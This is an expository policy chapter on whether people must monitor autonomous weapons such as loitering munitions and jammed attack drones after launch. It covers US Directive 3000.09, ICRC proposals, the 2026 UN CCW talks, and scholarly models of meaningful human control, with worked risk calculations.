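The British inquiry's reviewer recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off. Aircrew would then learn of a fault like the Tornado's while they could still act on it. In 2004 the Ministry of Defence said it was carrying out the inquiry's recommendations.

The Defense Science Board wanted better identification, better links between systems and more operator control. The Army upgraded the software, adjusted the displays and added oversight to the chain of people who approve an engagement. It also began training operators on incidents like those of 2003 and teaching them to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was accepting that the system is not always right.

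Hawley is less impressed by the results. By 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. US law had long required "positive human control" of such systems, in terms similar to the Pentagon's later Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. In Hawley's experience, however, officials were satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the console. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, particularly when operators faced unscripted events they had not trained for.

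## Rules on watching autonomous weapons after launch

A Patriot crew can follow its missile on a screen and abort it in flight, but once a loitering munition with no radio link has flown over the horizon, nobody can see what it has found or call it back. No treaty specifically about autonomous weapons exists yet to settle whether an army may use one that nobody can monitor after launch. American policy permits it under conditions, and the Red Cross has asked for supervision. Diplomats drafting international rules in Geneva spent part of 2026 arguing about how long human control has to last.

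Any rule is hardest to apply when the situation at the target changes after launch. Suppose a commander checks a field, sees only an enemy vehicle and launches a weapon at it. Ten minutes later a family drives into the field. The attack was lawful at launch but may no longer be lawful when the weapon strikes.

### A munition that searches and a drone that loses its pilot

A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds something to attack. With many models, an operator watches the video and picks the target. Israel's Harpy does not need an operator to do this. Its crew program a search area and launch it, and it then searches for radar signals and dives on a source that matches a type it is programmed to recognize.

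Newer munitions may be able to search for a wider range of targets. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could use artificial intelligence to find and select targets by itself. The agency listed a Chinese minicomputer with an Nvidia processor among the drone's parts. Such hardware could analyse video on board, but it does not show what the software was programmed to attack, or whether the drone ever struck something that no person had approved. The claim also comes from one side in the war. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists as saying that drones able to strike independently have been deployed in some cases, though not widely.

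Lost links are a more common problem. A pilot steers a small attack drone by video, but radio jamming often cuts the link as the drone approaches the enemy. Some drones now carry software to finish the attack. The pilot marks a truck on the screen, the software stores its appearance, and the drone keeps steering towards it after the video cuts out.

In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. It is well established that the Ukrainian and Russian armies both use such guidance, but the size of the improvement is less certain because front-line estimates do not come from controlled comparisons.

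The two weapons operate without human involvement for very different lengths of time. A jammed drone flying at 20 metres per second covers the last 500 metres in 25 seconds, towards a truck that a person has already chosen. A loitering munition may search for hours, and its crew may never learn which object it selected.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Both versions require weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service, which advises US legislators, explains that this requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. A commander can make all of those decisions before launch.

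The directive distinguishes weapons by what they can do once somebody has activated them:

- A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An *autonomous* weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.
- An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon does the same, but its design lets operators step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

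The third definition is about the weapon's design, so a ship's anti-missile gun meets it whether or not its crew are watching.

Supervision mainly makes approval easier. Senior officials normally have to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before the military fields it. An operator-supervised weapon can skip this review if, for example, it defends an occupied base or ship against sudden attacks and targets only objects, not people. A weapon that nobody can supervise needs the review, but the directive does not ban it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military urgently needs the weapon.

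Two of the directive's rules apply when a weapon loses contact. First, if communications fail, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform may attack only targets that an authorized operator has already selected. The jammed drone may therefore finish its attack on the truck, but it may not pick another target if the truck drives into a barn. Second, a weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further instructions from an operator. A weapon that has lost contact cannot get instructions, so it must end the attack.

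Neither rule protects the family in the field, because the munition can meet both and still hit them. The directive relies on testing and the commander's judgement to make such cases rare. It is also only a policy that binds the American military, and the Pentagon can revise it without a vote in Congress.

### From supervision to control over effects

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, asked for more in 2021. It wanted governments to ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and on the situations in which armies use them. It also wanted people to work with the weapons in a way that ensures "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation". On a strict reading, a loitering munition with no link to an operator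 fails this last requirement for its whole flight, and a jammed drone fails it for its last 25 seconds.

The ICRC's more recent proposals put less emphasis on supervision. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) calls for two new clauses in the draft that governments were discussing. One would ban weapons that a person's presence can trigger, and the other would restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Neither clause would require anyone to watch a weapon after launch.

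The second clause covers targets that stop being military objectives after launch. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. The bus is a military target only while the soldiers use it. A warship doesn't change in this way, so an unwatched weapon that attacks only warships is much less likely to strike something that has become civilian since launch. But the clause does not protect a family who drive up to a tank, because the tank is still a military objective. The question in that case is how many civilians the attack would harm.

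During the talks that followed, the ICRC said that the laws of war require people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. Supervision is one way to control those effects, so the statement is consistent with the 2021 position. However, it leaves an army more room to control them by restricting where and for how long the weapon can operate.

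### What the UN experts drafted

These talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts worked from 2024 to 2026 on possible elements of an agreement about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group decides by consensus, so any one government can block a decision.

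The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which records what the group had provisionally agreed by December 2025, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures to ensure it.

| Subject | The clause | Could a weapon that nobody can contact comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | None requires it | Yes |
| Intervention | The system must not significantly change its mission parameters "without human intervention" | Yes, if its software cannot rewrite its mission |
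| Deactivation | People can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", "and/or" it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself | Yes, with a timer that destroys it |
| Effects | Nobody may use the weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require | Only if the target area is predictable enough |

The "and/or" in the deactivation clause matters because "and" would require every weapon to have a way for people to switch it off, while "or" would allow a munition that simply blows itself up after 30 minutes. A timer limits how long the munition is dangerous, but it will not disarm the munition if a family arrives in the tenth minute.

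The draft relies mainly on limits rather than monitoring. Those responsible for using the weapon must be able to anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks it can make by itself. Other provisions call for realistic testing, training and measures against automation bias, which would help a crew decide whether they know enough about the weapon to launch it.

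### The argument about time

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair asked in 2025 whether people could control a system indirectly, for instance before it selects and attacks a target. The experts returned to this question at their last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) includes a transcript of part of the debate. The transcript was made by machine, so the quotations from it are approximate.

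The chair proposed that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, as long as they determine from the anticipated effects that the attack will comply with the law. Ireland wanted them to also keep the "capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system". A commander who sees an empty field before launch satisfies the chair's wording, but under Ireland's she would also need some way to act on her judgement after launch.

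Singapore objected that Ireland's wording seemed to demand constant control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where a threat can arrive within seconds. Israel rejected even the chair's wording because it could require a human determination for each use. It also argued that people can exercise judgement through design, mission planning and activation, without "continuous human supervision".

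Norway replied that Ireland's wording did not mean constant control. If the law requires a judgement at some point during an operation, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that point. A judgement made before activation will sometimes be enough, but the law also requires constant care to spare civilians, which means making a new assessment when circumstances change. Norway therefore proposed adding the words "including where reassessment is required by changing circumstances".

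Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. If giving effect to a judgement required only care, a commander could satisfy the rule by planning carefully, whatever the weapon could then do.

Norway has the stronger argument in this exchange, although its wording leaves a difficulty. A person cannot reassess an attack without first learning that circumstances have changed. An abort code, like a stop button, is of little use to someone without that information, so Norway's rule needs some form of monitoring, even if only by another drone or a soldier with a radio.

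Norway and Pakistan both accepted that people need not control a weapon directly and constantly. So even governments that wanted firmer wording gave little support to the strong version of the thesis, that a human must monitor the weapon in real time. They disagreed with Israel mainly about whether control can end at launch when the situation might change afterwards.

### What the experts kept and cut

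The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Shortly before, Turkey said for the record that it did not read the text as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript.

The chair also explained that whether the text covers a weapon depends on what the weapon can do, not on its purpose. A system may not be covered if people choose the specific group of targets it attacks, such as a particular enemy formation. It is covered if people choose only a class of targets, such as tanks, and the system decides which objects to attack. A munition that searches for any radar is therefore covered. A drone that can only finish an attack on the truck its pilot marked is probably not covered, but one that could also pick another truck by itself probably is.

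Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group to keep two clauses from a late draft. One said that only a human may change the target and mission parameters, and the other said that people must be able to deactivate or neutralize the weapon. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But states including Russia and the United States insisted on weakening other provisions, and references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability disappeared.

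These cuts matter most for weapons that nobody watches. An army that cannot correct a weapon in flight has to predict correctly what it will do, and without traceability the army may be unable to find out why the weapon did something else. The ICRC had called the predictability and reliability requirements essential to meaningful human control. Some of their content survives. The chair told a later meeting that the report requires people to be able to understand the weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances.

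### The November review conference

The experts' report went to the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, which met in Geneva for five days and ended early on 21 November 2026. By September, 76 states supported starting negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the 128 parties (about 55 per cent), which is far from consensus. Russia told a preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

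The conference agreed that the expert group should develop an instrument over the next two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, and that a binding protocol remains possible. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged its limits.

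The UN General Assembly offers another route, because it decides by vote and no single country can block a decision. In October its disarmament committee, the First Committee, approved a resolution with the support of 163 states. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. The full Assembly normally votes on such texts in December. Its resolutions do not bind governments as a treaty would.

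For now, an army that launches a weapon it cannot watch is bound by the general laws of war and its own country's rules. The new mandate does not settle whether a later agreement will mention monitoring.

### Three jobs for a human

Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, approach the problem by asking what the human is for. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they give her three roles:

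- As a *fail-safe actor*, she helps to prevent a malfunction from leading to an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them.
- As an *accountability attractor*, she makes it possible to hold somebody legally responsible if the weapon breaks the law.
- As a *moral agency enactor*, she ensures that a moral agent, and not a machine, takes decisions about people's lives, bodies and property.

The fail-safe actor has the greatest need for real-time monitoring. She can correct an error in flight only if she detects it or something alerts her to it. If correction is impossible, she can only refuse, before launch, to use a weapon that is too likely to fail.

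A person can serve as an "accountability attractor", someone who can be held responsible for what a weapon does, without watching it after launch. A commander who launches a munition with no communications link into a busy town can be responsible for the deaths because she knew she could not stop it. Holding her responsible is fair only if she had adequate information beforehand and real authority to refuse. Monitoring might make responsibility less clear if an operator with ten seconds to react becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a decision made much higher in the chain of command.

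The third role depends more on judgement than on watching. A pilot who marks a truck has decided to attack that truck, and the decision is hers even if nobody watches the last 25 seconds. A person who sends a munition to search for "vehicles" has made a much less specific decision. If she watches it select a van and does nothing, it is unclear whether she has decided to attack the van or has only let the machine's selection stand.

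Amoroso and Tamburrini connect these roles with five levels of control, which they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets, and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target, and a human must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets, while a human supervises and can abort.
5. A program attacks according to goals set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

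The rules would require the first two levels of human control by default and allow less control only under internationally agreed exceptions. They would depend on the mission and its targets, the surroundings, and features of the weapon that affect how predictable it is. For example, a fixed system that shoots down incoming missiles could operate at level 4, since its targets are objects and there is little time to approve each shot.

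Only level 4 has real-time monitoring of the weapon as its main safeguard. At levels 1 to 3 a human chooses or approves the target, but she may still need to watch afterwards in case the situation changes. The jammed drone begins at level 1, but its pilot can then do nothing more. A list based on how an attack starts does not fully capture this change. An unlinked loitering munition operates at level 5, so all three roles can be filled only before launch.

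The scheme's main advantage is that it does not require the same control over a missile defence gun as over a munition that searches for people. Its weakness is that governments would have to agree on the exceptions, which looks difficult because they could not even agree to "negotiate" in Geneva.

### Setting the limits before launch

One answer to the family in the field is to choose a target, area and time that make their arrival unlikely. Suppose civilians enter the field at random, on average once every five hours, and then stay. If r is the number of arrivals per hour and t is the number of hours between the last human look and the strike, the chance that someone arrives in between is

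1 − e^(−rt).

Here r is 0.2. The table compares three unwatched periods, assuming that the weapon strikes at the end of each.

| Weapon | Time since a person last looked | Chance that civilians have arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Munition searching for two hours | 2 hours | 33 per cent |
| Munition limited to a quarter of an hour | 15 minutes | 4.9 per cent |
| Drone jammed 500 metres from its target | 25 seconds | 0.14 per cent |

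For the jammed drone, the chance of an arrival in the last 25 seconds is about 1 in 700, so monitoring that period would prevent little harm of this kind if the pilot looked carefully before the link failed. The chance is much higher over the two-hour search. The arrival rate used here is invented, and the rate in a market street would be much higher, so even 15 minutes could be too long there.

An army can also give the weapon instructions for changes the army expects. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Kate Devitt, a researcher on autonomous systems, proposes *advance control directives*. She takes the idea from medicine, where patients can record which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide. A commander would likewise deliberate before a mission and authorize what the machine may do in specified circumstances. Devitt proposes the directives for operations that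 are too fast for a person to follow or too slow for anyone to concentrate throughout.

A commander could order the munition to break off its attack if any vehicle enters the field after launch. If the munition's camera detects 70 per cent of such arrivals, the chance that it strikes after two hours with civilians present falls from 33 to about 10 per cent. But the order can refer only to things the weapon can detect. It would not work for a Harpy, which detects radar signals, because a civilian car doesn't emit any.

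The medical comparison has two weaknesses. A patient accepts risks for herself, while a commander imposes them on other people. A doctor at the bedside can also see when a patient's instructions do not fit what has happened, but nobody is watching the munition to notice the same problem with a commander's orders. If the family arrive on foot, an order about vehicles will not save them, even though the commander would obviously have wanted it to.

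Limits set in advance work best for short flights, places that change slowly and targets that remain military. As with other oversight done in advance, someone must also revise these limits based on past attacks.

### Requiring a live link

The strictest rule would ban any attack that an operator cannot watch and abort. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control called for something close to this in 2014. Under such a rule, an operator who sees a family drive into the target area can call off the munition. She can also respond to other events that nobody foresaw, such as someone arriving on foot, a white flag or a school outing.

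The laws of war offer some support for requiring armies to monitor autonomous weapons after launch. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires an army to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Neither can become apparent if nobody is watching, and it would be perverse if an army could escape the duty to cancel by choosing not to look. However, the article limits many precautions to what is feasible, and states such as Turkey and the United States are not parties to the protocol.

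In practice, a link gives less protection than one might expect. Suppose it works 60 per cent of the time, the operator then notices the family 90 per cent of the time, and she aborts in time in 80 per cent of those cases. The probability that she saves them is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.43. For a two-hour search, this lowers the chance of striking with civilians present from 33 to about 19 per cent. Limiting an unwatched munition to one hour would reduce the risk by about as much, and the 15-minute limit would reduce it much further. An army with a reliable link should use both the link and a time limit.

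Requiring every drone to abandon its attack when it lost contact would also give the enemy an easy defence, because a jammer would protect a tank as effectively as armour does. Abandoning an attack can be dangerous too, because the drone comes down still carrying explosives. Armies under heavy jamming are therefore unlikely to accept a requirement to keep the link for the last few hundred metres of an attack.

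That objection is weak for the two-hour search. An army can program the munition beforehand to fly to an empty area and destroy itself if it loses contact early in the search, because nobody has yet approved a particular target. A reasonable rule might let a weapon without a link finish an attack on a target that a person has just seen and chosen, but not start a new attack among civilians.

### Relying on the chain of command

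Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum assign oversight to the whole organisation in *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), which combines three layers of control. The technical layer concerns the weapon, the socio-technical layer the people who operate it, and the governance layer the institutions that hold those people to account. Each layer includes tasks before, during and after the weapon's use. Verdiesen and her colleagues define accountability as an obligation to explain one's conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliamentary committee.

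This framework fits how armies work. One officer approves the munition's software, another chooses the field, a third launches, and an inquiry may later question all of them. It also avoids holding one operator responsible for everyone's decisions.

Whether it helps the family depends on the "during" phase. If a surveillance drone sees them arrive, its crew can tell headquarters, which can call off the munition if it still has a link. If it has no link, the chain of command can only watch and perhaps prevent the next attack, like the officers who supervise Nyholm's military robot.

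A related framework for military surveillance drones, also published in 2021, by Verdiesen, Andrea Aler Tubella and Dignum, uses only what people can observe before and after a flight. It can therefore be applied to a drone whose inner workings nobody understands, or to one that is out of contact. However, a surveillance drone normally returns with its records, while an attack drone destroys itself and whatever it recorded. If jamming cut the link, the pilot's last picture is from before the impact.

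To learn whether anyone had driven into the field, the army would then need another source, such as a second drone, a satellite image or witnesses on the ground. Without one, it would probably record the strike as a success and set the same limits for the next munition.
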